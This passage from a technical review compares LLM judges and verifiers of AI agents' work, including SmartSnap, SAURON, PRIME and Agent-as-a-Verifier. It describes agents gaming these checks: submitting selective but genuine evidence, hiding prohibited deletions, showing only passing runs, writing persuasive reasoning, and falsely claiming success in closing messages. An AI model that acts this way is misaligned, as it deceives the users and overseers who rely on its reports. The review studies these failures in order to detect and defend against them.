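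When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the request and hid only the requirements on form, such as length and keywords, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, so this test is more realistic. It resembles a system in which the judge sees a user's message but not the company's policy.

The harm was less clear on other tasks. On factual questions, accuracy fell by 3.7 points when the model revised using feedback from a judge without the background text, and by 3.0 points when it was told to revise with no feedback, so most of the loss may have come from revising at all. On arithmetic problems, revising without feedback lowered accuracy by 19 points, far more than revising in response to the judge's complaints did. The main support for not acting on complaints from a judge without the evidence is therefore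 the instruction-following test, where the researchers repeated the result with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

### Letting the agent choose its evidence

The agent often knows best where the proof is. It can also create proof while it still has access to the app, which a judge brought in later may not be able to do. In *SmartSnap* (2025), Cai, Qin and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University trained agents that operate Android phones both to complete tasks and to submit evidence that they had completed them.

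They rejected the agent's own summary as evidence because an agent has a reason to leave out its failures. They also rejected the final screenshot by itself, since an agent might fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page. Each piece of evidence in their system is a pair (aᵢ, oᵢ₊₁), an action and the observation that followed it. The agent submits only the step numbers, and a program retrieves the pairs from the record.

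If the existing record doesn't prove success, the agent can take another action to get better evidence. Suppose it has to install a browser extension. It clicks "Add extension" and the dialog closes, which doesn't prove much. It can then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit that observation as well.

The verifier, DeepSeek-R1, read the task, the agent's closing message and the evidence. In training, relevant evidence earned a reward of 0.2, even if it showed that the agent had failed, and proven success earned another 0.8. The verifier judged each submission three times, and at least two verdicts had to be favourable. The researchers also penalised agents for submitting too much evidence, partly to stop them from overwhelming the verifier. By the end, agents submitted about 1.5 items per task.

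On 138 test tasks, the success rate of one agent, based on Qwen3-8B, rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after training on examples from larger models, then to 36.2% after reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't train the same agent with a judge that read the full trajectory, so the results don't show that chosen evidence produces better rewards. They also don't report how many failed runs the verifier accepted. The success rates came from another LLM judge. The verifier could still read the agent's closing message, so the agent could still have persuaded it.

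An agent can mislead such a verifier without forging anything. Suppose the agent turns on a phone's dark theme at step 6 and accidentally turns it off at step 9. If it submits only step 6, the evidence is real but doesn't show that the theme ended up off. To catch this, the system would have to add the final state to whatever the agent submits.

*SmartSnap* tells its verifier to assume that anything missing from the evidence did not happen. This works well for things the user asked for, because an agent that shows no proof of success gets no credit, but it works badly for things the user prohibited. If an agent deletes some orders and leaves that step out of its evidence, the verifier will assume the deletion never happened. To check a prohibition, the judge needs positive evidence that nothing changed.

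### When silence is bad news

An agent choosing evidence for a judge is in a similar position to a seller deciding which facts about a product to show a buyer. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that in equilibrium the buyer expects any information the seller withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose agents' runs are equally likely to deserve any grade from 1 to 5. Each agent tries to get the highest grade, and can either show a log that proves its true grade or show nothing. At first, the judge gives silent agents the average grade, 3. Agents that deserve a 4 or 5 then do better by showing their logs. The remaining silent agents deserve an average of 2, so those that deserve a 3 now show their logs too. The average then falls to 1.5, so agents that deserve a 2 also show theirs. Only agents that deserve a 1 have nothing to gain from showing their logs, so the judge can safely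 give a 1 to any agent that shows nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument that a developer can let agents choose their own evidence and still learn the truth depends on several conditions that agents and LLM judges often don't meet.

The judge has to know that the agent could have shown the evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that unravelling breaks down when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs succeed, but the tools record proof for only 560 of them. The other 240 successful runs have no proof, and neither do the 200 failures, so a run without proof still has about a 55% chance of having succeeded. Failing every run without proof would reject 30% of the successful ones, while passing them all would accept every failure.

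Showing evidence also has to carry little or no penalty for the agent. A limit on the amount of evidence can break this condition. If a task has five requirements and the agent loses reward for submitting more than two items, it may omit evidence for the fifth only to avoid losing reward.

The evidence has to be hard to fake, and the judge has to know how the agent selected it. An agent that runs an unreliable test of a script five times can show the judge only the one run that passed. That run's log is genuine, but the judge can't learn much about the script from it without also knowing about the four failures.

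Finally, the judge has to be sceptical and able to detect what is missing. Zhang's atomic judge passed the incomplete list of Saipa's models without detecting what was missing. With a rubric written before the run, a judge could detect that the agent had submitted nothing for a requirement. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition between parties with opposing interests can help less sophisticated readers reach the right decision. For agents, this might mean rewarding a second model for finding evidence against each claim.

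Developers can meet the first condition by saving every tool output automatically, so the judge knows what the agent could have shown. But with a record that complete, a program rather than the agent can fetch the required evidence, and the judge no longer has to guess why the agent left it out.

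## Checking each claim in isolation and combining the results

After a program fetches the evidence for a claim, a judge must decide whether the evidence supports it, and a rule must combine the verdicts on many claims into one verdict on the agent's work. Sanayei and colleagues at Scale AI and the University of Arizona built SAURON, a system that does both, and they describe it in enough detail to trace a claim through every step.

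### How SAURON grades a run

SAURON marks each criterion in a rubric as "met" or "unmet". In the savings-report task mentioned earlier, the agent replied only that it had updated the report. The record behind that reply contained 51 events, and the rubric had 30 criteria. One criterion was that the Amazon total in the saved report had to match the account data the agent retrieved.

A small model first groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence. It puts the Amazon criterion with one about whether the agent checked the user's Chase account before reporting the total. Another model, the investigator, then works through each group. It can search the trajectory and the final files, but each query returns only a limited amount of text. For the Amazon criterion, it finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data.

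The investigator can't base a verdict on this mismatch yet. It first has to submit the mismatch in a fixed form:

a = (x, t, ℓ)

Here x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the locator. The claim might be "The saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data give $1,832.48". Its type is a discrepancy between two sources, and SAURON accepts that type only with a locator for each source. The other 11 types cover, for example, whether the agent called a tool, which of two events came first, and what the agent's final response contains.

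SAURON rejects a claim if a program can't retrieve the content at the claim's locator. In the developers' example, a claim that the agent emailed the report fails this check.

A program settles exact claims, such as the one about the $20,000 savings goal, by comparing values. It can also confirm that two events happened in a given order or that a tool call was never made. For free text, the program only checks that the expected words appear somewhere in the stored text, so "approved" would in principle match a note that reads "not approved".

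Claims that need interpretation go to the isolated check, where a model receives only the claim and the content at its locator. If that content exceeds 12,000 characters, a program cuts out the middle. The model is prompted to judge whether the source fully supports the claim "with no extrapolation", and it answers yes or no with a one-sentence reason. If the program can't parse the answer, SAURON rejects the claim.

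SAURON keeps every claim, including rejected ones, in an evidence store, and any criterion in the same group can cite an accepted claim. The investigator gets rejected claims back with the reason, so it can reword them or look elsewhere. As with EvidenceLoop, these retries give a false claim more chances to pass.

The investigator then proposes a verdict and cites the accepted claims behind it. A last component, the finalizer, checks that those claims are relevant and sufficient. The Amazon discrepancy supports a verdict of "unmet". If a criterion contains a word such as "every" or "none", the claims must also cover the whole set, because true claims about ten payments don't show whether an eleventh meets the criterion. In groups of eight or more criteria, a separate model call checks this coverage.

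If the investigator uses up its budget before reaching a verdict, the criterion defaults to "unmet" and is marked as missing evidence. Sanayei and colleagues call this the conservative choice, but it has the same weakness as *SmartSnap*'s rule about missing evidence. If a criterion describes bad behaviour, such as changing a subscription without permission, "met" means that the agent did it, so the default treats the agent as not having done it.

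Only the isolated check excludes the agent's account. The investigator reads an excerpt of the agent's final response and can open the agent's other messages, so the account may still influence which claims the investigator proposes. The investigator's instructions forbid it to give credit for a criterion solely because the agent claimed success.

### How well SAURON performs

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. Two people had graded each of the 2,586 criteria, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. About 30% of the final labels were "unmet".

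With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON detected unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.96. The strongest of four rivals, Gandalf, a judge that inspects the files and data an agent leaves behind, scored 0.92. SAURON wrongly marked 21 criteria as met and 44 as unmet, compared with 43 and 78 for Gandalf, and cost 23% less. It also outperformed Gandalf with each of the other seven models tested.

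Part of this lead comes from access to more evidence, since SAURON can search the trajectory and Gandalf normally can't. SAURON led Gandalf 0.97 to 0.90 on the 411 criteria about how the agent did the work, and 0.96 to 0.93 on the rest.

A second test gave the competing methods the trajectory as well. The researchers made 637 pairs of cases from recorded runs, each with one case containing a planted fault and one clean control. The 13 kinds of fault included deleting a tool call, changing a saved value, and adding a sentence to the final response about an action the agent never took.

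| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms on clean controls |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, with the full trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, with the full trajectory | 84% | 13% |

Autorubric is a simpler judge that normally reads only the agent's response. Even when given the trajectory, it could not inspect the final files, so it had little chance of noticing that a saved value had changed. Gandalf could inspect both the trajectory and the files and still missed many such conflicts. SAURON's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by at least 90 percentage points on the invented actions, but by only 69 points on actions that came too late, which was its worst result.

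SAURON's developers ran all of these tests, using runs from an internal collection and planted faults they had written. They also used 50 other runs from that collection to choose SAURON's evidence types and budgets, while the competing systems mostly ran with their default settings. This is normal practice, but it favours SAURON, and an independent test might show a smaller lead.

SAURON found a smaller share of the errors in TRAIL, a set of 148 recorded runs in which other researchers had labelled real mistakes. It located 73% of the labelled errors in general-assistant runs, compared with 55% for the better of two rivals, and 43% in software runs, compared with 24%. Planted faults seem easier to find than real ones, though the TRAIL runs came without the agents' final files, which probably made the task harder.

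### Whether isolation itself helps

To see which parts of SAURON mattered, Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and graded 860 criteria with each version.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost compared with full SAURON |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator can't search the trajectory | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| The investigator reads the whole trajectory at once | +0.01 | 3.03× |
| No isolated check | −0.03 | 0.66× |
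| No isolated check and no mechanical comparison | −0.03 | 0.60× |
| Every claim goes to the isolated check | 0.00 | 1.01× |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63× |

Access to the trajectory had five times the effect of the isolated check. The mechanical comparisons had no measurable effect, because exact claims were rare in this set and the isolated check handled them well.

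The loss of 0.03 comes from comparing an isolated check with no check at all, so it doesn't show that isolation helps. Testing isolation would require running the same check twice, once with only the claim and its source and once with the investigator's conversation added, and none of the versions did this. A second look at the evidence might account for the 0.03 difference even if the checking model had read everything the investigator wrote.

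Running a separate investigation for each criterion doesn't test isolation either, because the checker's input stayed the same. It does suggest that isolating the investigators from one another has little benefit.

### A second check that doesn't know the first answer

SAURON's checker reads a claim that already contains an answer, and a model inclined to agree with what it reads might accept the claim too easily. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) avoids this by withholding the answer. Its agent reviews records such as clinical-trial registrations and security advisories, and reports what conclusions the records justify.

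One experiment used 240 tasks in which the agent had to judge conditions from a text, such as whether a trial admits only adults, and support each judgment with an exact quotation. PRIME then ran the same model again on each condition in a fresh context. This second call received only the condition and the source text, not the agent's answer, quotation or conversation. A program accepted the agent's judgment only if the two answers agreed. Otherwise it returned a message that an independent check had not confirmed the judgment, without giving a reason that the agent could use to reword it.

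*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* uses the opposite design. Its second audit receives the first judge's response along with the same evidence, and the prompt describes that response as reasoning to audit, not as new evidence. An auditor that sees this reasoning can look for specific mistakes in it, but the reasoning may also persuade the auditor.

With PRIME's second check, the share of tasks with an unsupported conclusion fell from 4.6% (11 tasks) to 0.8% (two tasks). The average score for supported conclusions also fell, from 57.5 to 55.1 out of 100, because the check rejected some correct judgments. It rejected 46 of 262 correct judgments (about 18%) and accepted six of 25 wrong ones (24%).

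Those are high error rates for a single claim. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. Khosravi and Huo didn't try a second check that could see the agent's answer, so the improvement might have come from asking twice rather than from hiding the first answer.

### Allowing "unknown" as a verdict

A judge that must answer yes or no can't distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that the evidence doesn't address. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) lets the judge return "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". The method chooses among several solutions to a programming or reasoning problem and tries to write better ones if none looks reliable.

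The method fixes the requirements before the judge sees any solution. Some come from a standard list, and a model derives others from the problem. The judge must cite evidence records by identifier for each verdict. If the judge returns "satisfied" or "violated" without a valid citation, a program changes the verdict to "unknown".

In the first pass, the judge evaluates one solution against all the requirements in a single call, so it doesn't check each requirement in isolation. When a requirement needs another opinion, the judge reads the problem, that requirement, a description of what would support or refute it, and the evidence records. In programming tasks, these records include the code, compiler output and results of public tests. In reasoning tasks, they are the steps of the solution, so the judge still reads the argument that might mislead it.

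Tomihari and Ichikawa tested two models on eight benchmarks. Their method produced more accurate final answers than an existing selection method in nine of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, tied in four and did worse in three. The differences ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.0. These figures don't show whether the three-way verdict helps, because the method also writes new solutions. With Gemma 4 31B, it solved 18 of the 117 programming problems for which all five original solutions were wrong, which better verdicts on those five solutions couldn't have achieved.

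### Running a test instead of asking for an opinion

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the reading with tests that a computer can run. One model writes the acceptance criteria from the task and basic information about the starting state, without reading the agent's account, the trajectory or the finished work.

Other models then propose a test for each criterion, run it on a copy of the environment captured at the end of the run, and review the result. In the earlier export example, the test might compare the order numbers in the database with those in the March file. The reviewer receives the criterion, the test and the output. A log from the run can't satisfy a criterion about the final state. A crashed or unsuitable test counts as no evidence.

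Sun and colleagues evaluated the verifier on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with five recorded runs per task. In 36 of the tasks, some runs passed and others failed, so the verifier's choice mattered. It ranked a passing run first in 30 of these 36, while a judge that used the same model but scored only the transcripts did so in 24. Over all 89 tasks, the verifier ranked a passing run first in 80 and the transcript judge in 74. The transcript judge reached about 78 with another model and a different configuration.

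The scoring method may exaggerate this lead, because a task counts as a success if any of the runs tied for the top rank passed. The transcript judge gives finer scores, so it would rarely benefit from a tie. It also had no access to the finished environment. The result therefore gives some support to running tests on the finished work, but it can't show whether hiding the agent's account helped.

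| System | What the check reads | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON, by Sanayei and colleagues | One claim and the content at its locator | Agreement with human labels, and detection of planted faults |
| PRIME, by Khosravi and Huo | One condition and the source text, without the agent's answer | Unsupported conclusions with and without a second check |
| Verify–Repair–Reselect, by Tomihari and Ichikawa | All requirements at first, then one at a time, with records that may include the solution's reasoning | Correct final answers after repair and selection |
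| Agent-as-a-Verifier, by Sun and colleagues | One criterion, a test and its output | How often a passing run ranks first |

### When every claim has to pass

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to pass an answer only if every claim in it passes. Suppose an answer has n claims. Let b be the chance that the judge rejects a true claim, and a the chance that it accepts a false one. If its errors on different claims are independent, then:

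P(pass, if all n claims are true) = (1 − b)ⁿ

P(pass, if exactly one claim is false) = a(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹

An answer passes only if the judge accepts all n of its claims. If one claim is false, the answer passes only if the judge accepts both that claim and the n − 1 true ones.

If an answer contains 20 claims, and the judge rejects 2% of true claims (b) and accepts 10% of false ones (a), then a fully correct answer has all its claims accepted with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. An answer with one false claim has them all accepted with probability 0.10 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.07. Requiring every claim to pass therefore stops most false answers but also rejects a third of the correct ones. To pass 95% of correct answers, the judge could reject only about one true claim in 400.

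SAURON's error rate is in the same range as this made-up b. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which SAURON disagreed with the human labels and found that it had read 48 of them more strictly than people did. For example, it marked a criterion unmet because a report gave a billing date as "May 22" without the year. Those 48 are 1.9% of all criteria. At that rate, a run that deserved full credit on an average rubric of 26 criteria would get it about 61% of the time.

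In 62 of the 65 cases, the disagreement was about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Clearer criteria would therefore reduce these errors more than better evidence would.

The formulas assume that the judge's errors on different claims are independent, which is often false. Suppose a judge rejects no true claims in 95% of answers, but misreads the user's request in the other 5% and rejects 40% of the true claims there. It still rejects 2% of true claims overall, but about 95% of fully correct answers pass, instead of the 67% expected under independence.

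Shared errors do more harm when an answer contains several false claims. If the judge accepts each false claim 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts two given false claims only 1% of the time. But if both claims rest on the same forged file, the judge accepts both whenever it accepts the file, which is 10% of the time.

### Letting some claims fail

A developer can relax the rule so that one mistaken rejection doesn't fail an answer. The table compares four rules for 20 claims, using the same error rates and assuming independence. Five of the claims are critical and 15 are minor.

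| Rule | Fully correct answer passes | One critical claim is false | One minor claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims must pass | 67% | 7% | 7% |
| At least 19 of the 20 must pass | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| All five critical claims and at least 14 minor ones must pass | 87% | 9% | 70% |
| All 20 must pass, with each decided by a majority of three checks | 98% | 3% | 3% |

Allowing any one claim to fail is a poor solution, because an answer can then pass with the one false claim that the judge was supposed to catch. Averaging the claims' scores has the same problem. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one scores 95%, and an agent can raise that score by adding more true claims that are easy to prove.

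Separating critical claims from minor ones works better if someone decides before the run which are critical. In the export example, "the orders database is unchanged" is critical, while a claim about the file's name may not be. Sun and colleagues label each requirement "must" or "should". Work fails if it is proven to violate a "must". Violating a "should" can't fail the work, but it prevents a full pass and can lower the work's rank.

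Majority voting has the best result in the table, but the calculation assumes that three calls to a model make independent errors. Calls to the same model with the same input will often repeat the same mistake, as when GPT-4o gave nearly the same grades five times in Su's experiment. Using different models or different evidence would help more than repeating calls, although the errors can still overlap.

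Weights can also reflect how far to trust a judgment, instead of how much the claim matters. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news claims, compares a claim with each retrieved passage separately and gives weak or barely relevant passages less influence. Tomihari and Ichikawa calculate a weight from the judge's own uncertainty:

w = g(1 − u)(1 − H / log 3)

Here g is 1 if the judgment cites valid evidence and 0 if it doesn't, and u is the probability the judge assigns to "unknown". H is the entropy of the three verdict probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. Judgments with more weight move a requirement's score further from its starting value. The method then multiplies the scores of all the required items.

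Suppose the judge gives 80% to "satisfied" and 10% to each of the others, and cites valid evidence. The judgment gets a weight of about 0.38 and moves the requirement's score from 0.5 to about 0.69. If five requirements each have this score, the product of their scores is only about 0.15. Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that the product isn't the probability that a solution is correct, and that it depends on the number of requirements. It can rank solutions to the same problem, but a developer shouldn't use one pass mark for problems with different numbers of requirements.

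### Claims that support different conclusions

Some false claims, such as a wrong explanation of why the export failed, should count against only part of an answer. Sun and colleagues give each step of an agent's argument the weakest status among the steps it depends on, and they judge the finished work against its own criteria. A wrong explanation then weakens whatever the agent inferred from it but doesn't count against a working export. Since the user also asked why the export failed, the explanation needs its own criterion.

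Khosravi and Huo's system, PRIME, can reach a weaker conclusion when it can't justify the strongest one. In their example, a company investigates a security report if it has a description and either a severity rating with a reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. If nobody has reviewed the advisory, PRIME directs the agent to check for a link. If there's no link either, PRIME can still report that the description exists.

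In a test of 480 tasks where a program did all the checking, a system that could report only the strongest conclusion reported one in 9.8% of the tasks where some conclusion was justified. When it could also report weaker conclusions, that rose to 99%. Neither version reported anything unsupported, but the design guaranteed this because the checks were exact and used the same rules that defined the right answers.

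Like retries, alternative ways to prove a conclusion give a false one more chances to pass.

The rule for combining the results can also be wrong. Khosravi and Huo had a language model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into a set of rules. The rules were applied to 1,999 trial registrations and produced 70 conclusions stronger than those of an independent tracker. In 55 of these, the sponsor had filed a certification that can extend the deadline, and the model had left that extension out of its rules. Checking the individual claims more accurately wouldn't have corrected that omission.

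### What to do with undecided claims

The judge may leave a claim undecided because the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Suppose the judge marks each true claim as supported 95% of the time, contradicted 2% of the time, and undecided 3% of the time. If undecided claims count as failures, a fully correct answer with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time.

With abstention as a third outcome, the same answer would pass 36% of the time, fail 33% of the time and remain undecided 31% of the time. Abstaining doesn't pass any more correct answers, but the developer learns which answers need more evidence or a human reviewer. Sun and colleagues use a finer scale: "verified", "supported", "partial", "unverified" and "refuted". They rate work "unverified" if it passes every check but has only logs as evidence.

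Abstention is harder to use in training, where each run needs a reward. If an undecided run gets a higher reward than a failed one, an agent can gain by making its failures hard to check. Leaving undecided runs out of training creates a similar incentive, because the agent avoids the penalty for any failure the judge can't confirm. If undecided runs get the same reward as failures, the agent loses credit for good work whenever the tools record too little to confirm it.

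SAURON gives a plain "unmet" and uses the missing-evidence marker to show people which verdicts to review. Only two of its 65 disagreements with the human labels came from an exhausted budget, so the default made little difference in that test. The default would matter more for agents whose tools keep poor records.

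## What is gained and lost when the agent's reasoning is withheld

SAURON's isolated check doesn't see the agent's account, but its developers never tested whether leaving it out improves the verdicts. In theory it shouldn't, because an ideal judge can ignore anything it reads and so never does worse with more information.

### Why an ideal judge would read everything

Write U(v | e, A) for the expected value of giving verdict v when the evidence is e and the agent's account is A. Then:

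average over A of [best U(v | e, A)] ≥ best over v of [average over A of U(v | e, A)]

A judge that reads the agent's account and then picks the best verdict does at least as well as one that must pick without knowing what the account contains, because the first judge could still give the same verdict every time.

In a made-up case, agents claim completion after 95% of their successful runs and 45% of their failed ones. The table shows how many verdicts three judges get right on two batches of 1,000 runs.

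| Judge | Evidence gives each run a 40% chance of success | Evidence gives each run a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't read the account | 600 | 800 |
| Reads it and gives it the right weight | 710 | 800 |
| Reads it and trusts it too much | 710 | 630 |

In the batch where 40% of runs succeed, a run has a 58% chance of success if the agent claims completion and a 6% chance if it doesn't. A judge that can't see the agent's account can't use this difference, so it rejects every run. In the batch where 20% succeed, a run with a claim has only a 35% chance of success, so the ideal judge still rejects it. The overtrusting judge puts that chance at 83% because it assumes that only 5% of failed agents claim completion. It passes 550 runs, 360 of which failed.

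For a fixed set of runs, withholding the agent's reasoning can improve verdicts only if the judge would otherwise give it too much weight. Withholding it can also help if agents adapt to what the judge reads. An agent rewarded for making its reasoning persuasive may work on that instead of the task, which leaves even an ideal judge with worse runs to evaluate.

### Removing honest reasoning from web agents' runs

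*Gaming the Judge* also had the judges grade the runs again with the original, unaltered reasoning removed. Recall fell, by up to about 13 percentage points for o4-mini. F1 also fell, and precision barely improved.

A calculation from the published rates shows that this was a poor trade. Of the 800 runs, 440 succeeded and 360 failed. With the reasoning, o4-mini passed 353 of the successes and 23 of the failures. Without it, if recall fell by 13 points and precision stayed the same, o4-mini passed about 296 successes and 19 failures. It would therefore have rejected about 57 more successes and caught about four more failures.

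The researchers think judges failed to interpret the actions without the agent's explanation. In one example from the paper, the action log shows only a click on element 147, and the agent's accompanying text identifies it as the "Go" button of a map search. A program could record the button's label, so the judge wouldn't have to rely on the agent's word for it. The study didn't test how much of the lost recall this would recover.

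The labels may exaggerate the loss of recall from withholding the reasoning. GPT-5 labelled 500 of the runs after reading the agents' reasoning. If the reasoning led it to count some failures as successes, a judge that correctly rejected those runs without reading the reasoning would appear to have missed successes. GPT-5 agreed perfectly with a human annotator on 50 tasks, but the scores published for two other models on the same tasks imply that at most four of the runs had succeeded, which is too few to show how well GPT-5 recognises success.

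Removing the reasoning completely prevents this kind of persuasion. Without it, an original run and its rewritten version are identical, so the rewriting can't change the verdict. The remaining question is whether this protection is worth the lost recall.

### Stricter or more discerning

*Gaming the Judge* argues that removing the reasoning, like the other measures tested, mostly makes judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from false progress. A stricter judge rejects more failed runs but also more successful ones. A more discerning judge would make fewer errors of one kind, passing failures or rejecting successes, without making more of the other.

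The measures d′ and c, introduced earlier for judges of image questions, separate discernment from strictness. Under the same assumption about o4-mini's precision, removing the reasoning makes the judge stricter (c rises from 0.34 to 0.58) but also less discerning (d′ falls from 2.37 to 2.06). The researchers' description may therefore be too favorable to removing the reasoning from ordinary accounts.

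A strict judge can look like a good detector. In Mohammadi's customer-support simulation, the judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs for four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, since it saw the same text in both. Mohammadi recommends subtracting one flag rate from the other:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

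The result here is zero for all four kinds of fault, although judged by recall alone, the judge would appear to find up to three-quarters of them.

Reading more of the record can also make a judge stricter without making it better at telling successful runs from failed ones. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave four judges the full conversations, tool calls and company policies from 1,240 runs by two customer-service agents. GPT-6 Sol passed only 7% of the failed runs and 21% of the successful ones, a gap of 14 points. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failed runs and 81% of the successful ones, a gap of 24 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest gap, 47 points.

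GPT-6 Sol was strict partly because the policies forbid calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two agents, did this in every conversation. The benchmark's own check ignores the rule and looks only at the final database. On the retail tasks, that check put Claude 9 points ahead of GPT-4o, the other agent, while GPT-6 Sol put it 18 points behind. GPT-6 Sol may have been right about the rule, but a developer who used its scores to find out which agent completed more retail requests would have picked the wrong one.

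### When the answer can stand alone

The factual questions that Tu and colleagues used are a better case for withholding the reasoning, because a short answer can be understood without it in a way that a click on element 147 can't. Subtracting the false acceptance rate from recall measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that passes everything or nothing scores zero. The table applies this measure to Qwen3-8B's answers to two sets of questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Most of the answers in both sets were wrong.

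| Judge | Natural Questions, answer alone | With reasoning | HotpotQA, answer alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 54 | 58 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46 | 52 | 47 | 25 |

Seeing the reasoning lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. On HotpotQA, even the two stronger judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected many more right ones. Tu and colleagues point out that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. A judge that finds the fault may reject the answer, even though it was told to grade only the answer.

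A judge's overall agreement with the correct labels can rise even as it gets worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement rose from 76% to 84% when it saw the agent's reasoning, because it rejected more answers and 77% of all the answers were wrong. But the gap between the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 62 points to 48.

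The opposite happens when nearly all the answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B got 94% right. As a judge of those answers, it agreed with the correct labels 75% of the time without the reasoning and 95% of the time with it. But with the reasoning it passed 99% of all answers. It passed 87% of the wrong ones, compared with 40% without the reasoning, though both figures are rough because there were only 30 wrong answers.

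### A coding agent's final message

Li also ran a randomised experiment on whether an agent's closing message makes judges more lenient. The experiment used 2,100 attempted fixes from 21 configurations of a coding agent, each of which had worked on the same 100 software issues. Software tests had already shown which fixes worked, and about 820 had failed.

Each judge graded every patch (the set of code changes) in three versions. The first had only the issue and the patch, the second added the agent's final message, and the third instead added a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The third version is a placebo that shows whether adding a message changes the verdict regardless of its content.

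Li had predicted that the agent's own message would raise false acceptance. It didn't.

| Judge | False acceptance, own message compared with patch alone | False acceptance, own message compared with unrelated message | Recall, own message compared with patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −1.2 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | +0.2 points | −0.4 points |
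| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | +0.7 points | −0.4 points |

All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the comparison with the patch alone, the upper limits of the 95% intervals are increases in false acceptance of 1.0 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge, so a large average effect is unlikely. One judge may have reacted differently to different agents, but the samples for each agent were small. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through and gave too few verdicts to add much evidence.

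The result is good evidence that ordinary closing messages did little harm in this setting. It doesn't cover the agents' step-by-step reasoning, which the judges never saw, or messages written to mislead.

The judges were still unreliable when the message was hidden. In Li's main study, which covered 35 agents and 250 issues, judges saw only the issue and the patch. GPT-6 Sol passed 40% of the typical agent's failed patches, and the other two judges passed about 66%. A wrong patch by a capable agent can evidently convince judges without any explanation. On the same issues, judges passed failed patches by the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those by the less capable half.

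Some of those failed patches may have been correct. Another model disputed the test results for 23% of a sample of failed patches that at least two judges had passed. Allowing for possible test errors lowered the average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and more capable agents still had higher rates.

### False claims of success

The closing message seems more dangerous when the agent claims to have done something it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. For example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no such refund.

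Advani examined 1,730 failed runs by eight models on simulated customer-service tasks. The agent claimed success at the end of 36% of them. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Five judges then assigned failure scores to about 95 false successes and about 105 real ones. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge scored a random false success higher than a random real one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

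| Judge | Full record | Closing message removed | All the agent's prose removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges slightly, and removing all of the agent's prose helped three. But with so few runs, each figure could be off by about 0.08 by chance, so most of these differences mean little. No judge did well in any version. Claude reached only 0.632 even when it read the full record and the list of actions the task required.

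Missing evidence may be part of the reason. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters in the transcripts prepared for a separate set of detectors. If the judges read the same transcripts, they may have lacked the evidence they needed, whether or not they saw the agent's prose.

Advani blames confident language, because judges rated runs that contained it as much more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still rated false successes as more complete than honest failures even with all the agent's prose removed. Something else in the record must have influenced them, perhaps the tool call left when an honest agent hands the customer to a human colleague.

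A second benchmark, AppWorld, is weaker evidence than it looks. Its agents write no closing message, and the judges read only a list of calls to apps such as email and payments. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54. But this test compared false successes with honest failures, so every run had failed. A perfect judge would have rejected them all and had no reason to score one group differently from the other.

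In a small additional test, GPT-4o rewrote closing messages that honestly admitted failure so that they confidently claimed success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). A false claim about the outcome in a closing message can therefore sway a judge.

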